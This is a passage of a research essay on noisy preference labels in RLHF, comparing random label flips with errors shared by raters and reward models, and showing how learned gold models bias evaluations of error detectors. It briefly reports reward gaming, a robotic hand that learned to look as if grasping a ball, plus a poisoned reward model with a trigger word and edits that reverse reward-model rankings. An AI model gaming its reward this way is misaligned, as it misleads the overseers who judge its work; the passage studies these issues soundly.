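Only the myopic teacher makes shared errors. It prefers a robot that stumbles early and recovers to one that walks well and stumbles at the end, and any other teacher with the same fault would make the same choice. Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time to see the effect of each. The two learning methods they tested performed well when the teacher skipped questions or declared ties, but often did badly when the teacher was stochastic or made random mistakes.

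In August 2026, *To Go Far, Go Together* applied all five departures at once, with 10% random flips. Its clips last 25 steps, and each step counts for 10% less than the one after it, so the last seven steps account for 56% of the total weight. The researchers trained each reward model until it matched the true preferences on at least 90% of held-out comparisons, so the myopic weighting can't have distorted the models badly. Combining the departures makes the labels more varied, but the results can't isolate the effect of the shared errors.

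Noise can follow a pattern without being an error that raters share. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) flips labels more often when the options are close, and describes this as more realistic than uniform noise. Pan and colleagues observe that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. But if raters guess independently on difficult pairs, their guesses still average out over many labels.

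A better simulator for this purpose would have an adjustable amount of shared error. *ABC-Align* (2026) includes such a simulator in an experiment where the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. Its biased teacher uses the true weights plus a shift of size μ in a fixed random direction. The fraction of pairs the teacher mislabels equals the angle between its weights and the true weights, divided by 180 degrees. With typical weights and a shift at right angles to them, that is about 7% at μ = 1 and 25% at μ = 4.5. A linear proxy trained on enough of the teacher's labels would learn the shifted weights and disagree with very few of those labels, so almost every error would go undetected.

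Min and colleagues built similar raters from human scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A simulated expert called Alice subtracts points for verbosity, while a simulated non-expert called Bob adds them. Bob's labels on 8,218 pairs match Alice's preferences about 73% of the time. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels would produce about as many errors, but Bob's errors follow from the weights given to the scores.

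Alice labels only 432 validation pairs. Influence functions are used with these pairs to identify Bob's suspicious labels, and Bob then adjusts his weights. This raised his agreement with Alice by 15.8 percentage points on average, while two methods based on distance from Alice's pairs lowered it. As in the length experiment, the correction depends on a source outside the labels being tested. The simulation also makes Bob's task easier than a real rater's, since he and Alice give every response the same four scores and differ only in how they weight them.

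### Why start with random flips

Random flips are still a sensible first test. The researcher knows how many labels are wrong, and the errors are unrelated to length, topic or difficulty. If a detector fails, the cause is therefore the detector or the reward model rather than a peculiarity of the errors. Lee and colleagues make a similar case for their benchmark. They accept that no single departure accurately models a person, but argue that testing each one separately shows its effect. People also make careless mistakes, and the agreement figures from Stiennon and colleagues fit a model in which all inconsistency is independent.

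A detector that relies on the reward model's own margins or uncertainty should therefore be able to find random flips before anyone tries it on shared errors. RW-DPO found less than a third of the random flips in Luo and colleagues' language-model experiment, so there is little reason to expect it to find shared errors, which are harder. Finding random flips first matters less for a detector that targets a known bias. For example, influence functions with a concise validation set might find length errors quite well but random flips badly.

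The next test could keep the error rate at 25% and gradually replace random flips with shared errors. Researchers would need to report the detection rate for each kind separately, because a combined rate can be misleading. In the earlier example with equal numbers of random and shared errors, the detector finds 50% of the wrong labels overall, but it finds 90% of the random errors and 10% of the shared ones.

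## What a learned gold model leaves out

In a simulation, the gold model is right by definition, so the researcher can count a detector's hits and false alarms exactly. This is enough to answer some questions, such as whether ensemble variance rises when a quarter of the labels are flipped.

Most researchers, though, run simulations to learn about human labels. A gold model's labels sometimes differ from what people want, and these errors can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

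### Which way the gold model's mistakes push the result

The example in the previous section has 1,000 pairs, 250 random flips, and a proxy that agrees with the gold model on 90% of pairs. If the gold model picks the response people would reject in 200 of those pairs, then a label in those 200 is correct only if it was flipped.

| Gold model's choice | Label | Pairs | Flagged by the proxy | By the gold model's standard | By people's standard |
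|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | flipped | 200 | 180 | errors found | errors found |
| right | not flipped | 600 | 60 | false alarms | false alarms |
| wrong | flipped | 50 | 45 | errors found | false alarms |
| wrong | not flipped | 150 | 15 | false alarms | errors found |

The detector finds 225 of the 250 labels that are wrong according to the gold model, but only 195 of the 350 that are wrong according to people.

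This proxy reproduces the gold model's mistakes as reliably as its correct choices. If the proxy instead chooses as people would on 90% of all pairs, including those the gold model gets wrong, the simulation understates how good the detector is.

| | Recall, gold standard | Recall, people's standard | Precision, gold standard | Precision, people's standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy copies the gold model's mistakes | 90% | 56% | 75% | 65% |
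| Proxy avoids most of them | 74% | 90% | 49% | 83% |

A short formula covers both cases. Let g be the share of pairs the gold model gets wrong, and c the share that both models get wrong. A pair has only one wrong choice, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The proxy therefore gains undeserved credit on a share c of the pairs and loses deserved credit on a share g − c, which gives

measured accuracy = true accuracy + 2c − g.

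The proxy looks better than it is if it shares more than half of the gold model's mistakes. A proxy that makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the gold model can't share that many, so it looks worse than it is.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, graded language models' multiple-choice answers against those of another model, the judge, instead of the correct answers. The grades were too high for models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the judge's company, and too low for more accurate models.

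### A truth that a proxy can learn

A proxy is the same kind of model as the gold model, so with enough data and parameters it could reproduce the gold model almost perfectly. People's preferences may not fit one score per response. For example, someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They might also look up a fact, such as the year of the Great Fire, before choosing.

Labels that reward models have corrected seem easier to learn. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained a model on HH-RLHF with DPO, and its preferences matched 72% of the labels in the test set. After they cleaned the data with the help of eight reward models, the figure was 83%. Cleaning may have removed some real mistakes, but it also removed human choices that reward models can't easily reproduce.

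If a proxy can learn the gold model more accurately than it can learn human preferences, a simulation makes a detector look better than it would on human labels. By the earlier formula for flagging every contradicted label, precision at a 25% flip rate rises from 46% to 62% when the reward model's accuracy rises from 72% to 83%. The simulation can also make ensemble variance look more useful than it would be on human labels. When a proxy can learn the truth, much of its error comes from having too little data, which tends to make the members of an ensemble disagree. If no proxy can represent what people want, all the members may learn the same imperfect ranking and show little variance.

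The proxies in the experiments by Gao and colleagues were all smaller than the gold model, so they couldn't copy it perfectly. That reduces the problem, but even a small proxy has the right form for modeling the gold model, and nobody knows whether it has the right form for modeling human preferences.

### Shared pretraining

The gold model, the proxies and the optimised language models in those experiments all started from pretrained GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not transfer to real settings, for instance "because there is substantial correlation between RMs" (reward models).

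Reward models inherit preferences from the language models they start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

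Christian and colleagues then used ten leading reward models to score lists of words as answers to 54 such prompts. The Llama-based models tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The pretrained language models already showed the same difference. The team also trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings, and found that more preference data did not easily remove the difference.

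If the gold model and the proxy are both built on Llama, they share a bias before the proxy is trained on any labels. On pairs where people would choose differently, both models are wrong, but the simulation marks the proxy correct. Shared pretraining therefore raises c in the formula. It also keeps ensemble variance low on these pairs, because every member starts with the same bias. This low uncertainty should count against the ensemble, but the simulation counts it in the ensemble's favour.

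Kim and colleagues measured how much a common origin affects whether models make the same errors, though they studied language models answering questions rather than reward models. Across 349 models and about 12,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Sharing an architecture added about 8 percentage points and coming from the same company added about 7, so most of the agreement has some other source.

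### Scores far from the gold model's own training data

Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in gold score to optimisation, which moves the language model's responses away from the proxy's training data. But the gold model was also trained on a limited set of comparisons. If an optimised model produces responses unlike any in those comparisons, the gold score may be no more reliable than the proxy score.

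Even ordinary responses can expose this weakness. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested three kinds of edit that can reverse a reward model's ranking without changing what the responses mean. The researchers tried the first, a trigger word in the prompt, only on a reward model with deliberately poisoned training data. The other two work on ordinary reward models. For one, a program found the five positions in each response that most affected the score, and GPT-4o reworded the text there, repeating the process until the ranking reversed or 15 rounds had passed. For the other, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one. The table gives results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong public reward model.

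| Test pairs | Ranked correctly before editing | Of these, reversed by rewording | Of these, reversed by added sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmlessness) | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 28.4% | 63.1% | 85.0% |

These are worst cases, because the rewordings came from a deliberate search for reversals. The paper also assumes that the edits don't change people's preferences, which is plausible when an edit swaps in a synonym but less so when it adds a warning that the answer may be harmful. Still, a gold model with this weakness would sometimes give opposite labels to two pairs that mean the same thing, and a proxy that ranked both pairs consistently would be marked wrong on one of them.

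Optimisation also searches for wordings that the proxy scores highly. It doesn't target the gold model's weaknesses, but it will find those the proxy shares.

Errors in a learned gold model could make an uncertainty measure look either worse or better than it is. If the proxy and gold models overrate the same strange responses, the gold score keeps rising, and an ensemble's penalty on those responses looks unnecessary. If the gold scores only become more erratic, the gap between proxy and gold scores widens with distance from the training data. An uncertainty measure that grows with distance will then predict the gap well and appear to detect proxy errors, even though the gap comes partly from the gold model's errors.

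This problem mostly doesn't affect tests on training labels, because the pairs usually come from a language model that has not yet been optimised. It matters more for uncertainty penalties like those of Coste and colleagues.

Researchers could also screen the gold model's labels. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a classifier that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many features. On HH-RLHF, the classifier was 94.6% accurate at distinguishing unedited pairs from reworded pairs that had reversed the Skywork model's ranking. But it was trained on the same kind of edits, and responses from an optimised model may be unusual in other ways.

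### What people want is never measured

A simulation's results measure any gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not any gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues call the second gap an "additional source of overoptimization" that is "not captured in the setting of this paper", and they consider this the main limitation of their work. One of their examples is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

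A gold model trained on those raters' labels would reward the appearance of grasping. A proxy that also rewarded the appearance would score perfectly, and if a random flip made a label favour a real grasp, that label would count as an error.

A gold model's mistakes can bias a test in either direction, depending on whether the proxy copies them. The proxy is likely to copy mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as a preference for length, or that come from shared pretraining. Other mistakes are specific to one gold model, and these make good proxies look worse than they are.

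*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) treats ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the ground truth. The Skywork model from the table above matches ArmoRM's labels 72% of the time on examples from RewardBench 2, a test of reward models. It matches the benchmark's own answers 87% of the time, according to *Preference Instability in Reward Models*. If the two papers count examples in the same way, which they may not, at most 13 of the 28 percentage points that ArmoRM's labels mark as errors are also errors by the benchmark's answers. The remaining 15 or more are cases where the Skywork model is right and ArmoRM is wrong. An uncertainty measure that correctly gave high confidence in those cases would look overconfident when tested against ArmoRM's labels.

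AlpacaFarm is one of the few simulations whose designers checked its results against human judgement. As the second section described, one training run gained ten points when scored by the simulated truth but showed no gain when people judged it.

### Reward models as judges of human labels

Studies of real preference data often have the same problem when they use reward models to decide which human labels are wrong. Yeh and colleagues had eight high-scoring public reward models, which they called gold reward models, vote on every label in HH-RLHF.

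| Models that agreed with the human label | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 37.1% |

They concluded that more than a quarter of the dataset is of doubtful quality. To find out why, they asked three annotators to judge 160 pairs, 40 from each group, and to explain their choices. The more reward models had supported a label, the more often the annotators agreed with it, so the votes carry information about human judgement. Many pairs with mixed votes contained two bad responses, so neither label is really right.

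Where no reward model supported the label and the annotators also opposed it, Yeh and colleagues attribute 64% of the cases to plain mislabelling. They later write that 64% of human mistakes fall in this group, but their figures don't support that claim, because the 64% is a share of the cases within the group and doesn't count mistakes elsewhere. If raters and reward models make the same mistake, the label will be among the 37% with unanimous support.

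Yeh and colleagues' cleaning method reversed labels that none of their eight reward models supported and dropped harmlessness pairs whose labels only one to three supported. They then trained one model on the cleaned data and another on the original data. On 100 prompts, GPT-4o rated the first model's answers as good as or better than the second's 77% of the time, and a ninth reward model also gave them higher scores. Both the corrections and their evaluation therefore relied on models, though different ones. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward models may not match true human preferences, and hope that using eight reduces individual biases. The benchmark that Yeh and Li later built also scores cleaning methods with a held-out reward model.

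### When corrected labels become the ground truth

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to save human effort. GPT-4o labels every pair, a reward model trains on those labels, and people then relabel a small number of pairs with low or negative margins. The experiments used labels from public datasets instead of having people relabel the pairs.

Before their experiments, the researchers trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label it contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. They used the resulting labels as the ground truth in all their experiments.

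They reversed these labels because the public labels contain many mistakes, which would otherwise be mixed up with the difficult pairs that the method is supposed to find. To check that the reversals did more good than harm, they trained language models on both versions of the labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the answers with those of the starting model. On HH-RLHF, the win rate was 55.7% with the reversed labels and 51.0% with the originals. On the summaries, it was 60.2% and 59.4%, a difference small enough to be chance with 4,000 test prompts.

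A net improvement doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels were wrong, though. Reversing them also makes the main test circular, because the first reward model then agrees with every label. The data no longer includes any human choice that this model couldn't fit, and those choices are the most likely to defeat a method that detects errors from another reward model's margins.

Having people relabel only 6% of HH-RLHF raised accuracy from 74.7% for GPT-4o's labels to 89.6%, and a reward model trained on the whole relabelled dataset reached 91.8%. These figures measure agreement with the altered labels. The finding that the method beat full human annotation, with a win rate of 58.1% against 55.7%, also depends on those labels. A quarter of the "human" labels behind the 55.7% are the opposite of what the raters chose.

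Two groups have published corrected versions of the same dataset, one reversing 25% of the labels and the other 7%. The versions therefore differ on at least 18% of the pairs, so at least one of them must have many wrong labels.

### Gold models from other families

One remedy is to build the gold model and the proxies on different language models, as Aouad and colleagues did with a Llama gold model and Qwen3 proxies. Similarly, Xu and colleagues used Claude as their judge because GPT-4o had supplied the first labels and language models tend to favour their own output.

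This should help with leanings that belong to one family, like the preference for "Freedom". The gold model still has the leaning, but the proxy is less likely to share it. The proxy will therefore sometimes be wrongly penalized for disagreeing with the gold model, where it would otherwise have been wrongly credited for agreeing.

Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event pushes the errors of all forecasters, human or model, in the same direction. But the paper puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at only 0.1 to 0.3.

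Better models won't necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. A stronger gold model makes fewer mistakes, which lowers g, but a strong proxy may share a larger fraction of those that remain.

### Several gold models

Researchers can also repeat the evaluation with other gold models. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) reports that a language model trained on a weak model's feedback can do better than one trained on human feedback. The result held with two further gold reward models, so it wasn't specific to the first. But if reward models in general score the answers that machine feedback encourages too highly, that shared bias could produce the same result, and testing with more reward models wouldn't reveal it.

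Disagreement between judges is more informative. In one experiment, Yeh and Li trained a model on a cleaned version of HelpSteer2 using CPO, a method similar to DPO. GPT-4o rated its answers at least as good as those of the model trained on the uncleaned data 70.5% of the time, but the gold reward model's average score fell from 6.92 to 4.31. A researcher using only one of these judges would have reached a confident conclusion about the cleaning that depended on the choice of judge.

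Voting doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Afrin and Shihab give a more precise use for a second gold model. Suppose a gold model's score is the true quality plus an error η that is unrelated to the proxies' errors. A proxy's error measured against this gold model is then its true error minus η. Because the same η is subtracted for every proxy, it looks like a mistake that all the proxies share.

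For example, suppose five proxies have independent errors with a variance of 1. Their average has an error variance of 0.2, and the average disagreement between them (the ensemble variance) is 0.8. If the gold model's error η also has a variance of 1, the measured error variance of the average rises to 1.2, while the disagreement stays at 0.8. An earlier example, in which the proxies shared an error, gave the same two numbers. A researcher would conclude that ensemble variance misses most of the proxies' error, when most of the measured error comes from the gold model.

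With two gold models, a researcher can measure the average proxy's error against each one and take the covariance of the two measurements. If the gold models err independently, their errors cancel and the covariance is 0.2, the correct value. If their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the average in the forecasting study, the covariance is 0.97, which is hardly better than using one gold model. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend two different kinds of source, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, over two similar language models.

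### Human spot checks

People can judge a sample of the pairs to estimate how often the gold model is wrong. Yeh and Li compared human judgements with GPT-4o's on 50 examples and found high agreement. With a sample that small, though, an observed agreement of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs, the margin would fall to 2.5 points, and AlpacaFarm puts the price of 1,000 human labels at only $300.

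The choice of pairs matters as much as the number. The sample needs pairs on which the gold model and the proxy agree, because errors there make a detector look better than it is, and sampling only disagreements would miss them. The check by Yeh and colleagues was well designed in this respect, because a quarter of its pairs came from the group with unanimous votes. To test an uncertainty penalty, the sample also needs responses from late in optimisation, where the gold scores are least trustworthy.

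People who check labels can still make the mistakes that raters share. The three annotators reached only fair to moderate agreement with one another, even with time to explain their choices.

### Tasks with checkable answers

For some tasks, a program or a reference answer can determine which response is right, so nobody has to trust a learned model, and mistakes that all models share can be detected. The studies of forecasting and Colombian law could measure shared errors only because the correct answers were known. For the same reason, the maths experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* could show that accuracy fell while the evaluators' scores rose.

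Checkable answers also show how badly a gold model can fail outside its strengths. The Skywork model scored 87% on RewardBench 2 but ranked only 28.4% of the TruthfulQA pairs correctly. If it supplied the gold labels for those pairs, nearly three quarters would be wrong, and flipping a label at random would usually correct it.

Even here, a learned model helped determine the correct labels. The better response in each pair was TruthfulQA's reference answer. The worse one came from a language model, and the researchers counted it as wrong if BLEURT, a neural network that rates how similar two texts are, gave it a low score. A correct answer in unusual words could therefore have counted as wrong, which may explain part of the low figure. A program that checks a number or runs code avoids this problem.

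Checkable tasks would also allow a test with real raters. Researchers could show people pairs in which one answer is verifiably correct, such as the two dates for the Great Fire, and record which one they choose. The wrong labels would then be human mistakes instead of random flips, and researchers could identify them all without a gold model. However, the test would cover only correctness, and many preference labels concern tone, clarity or level of detail, which no program can check.
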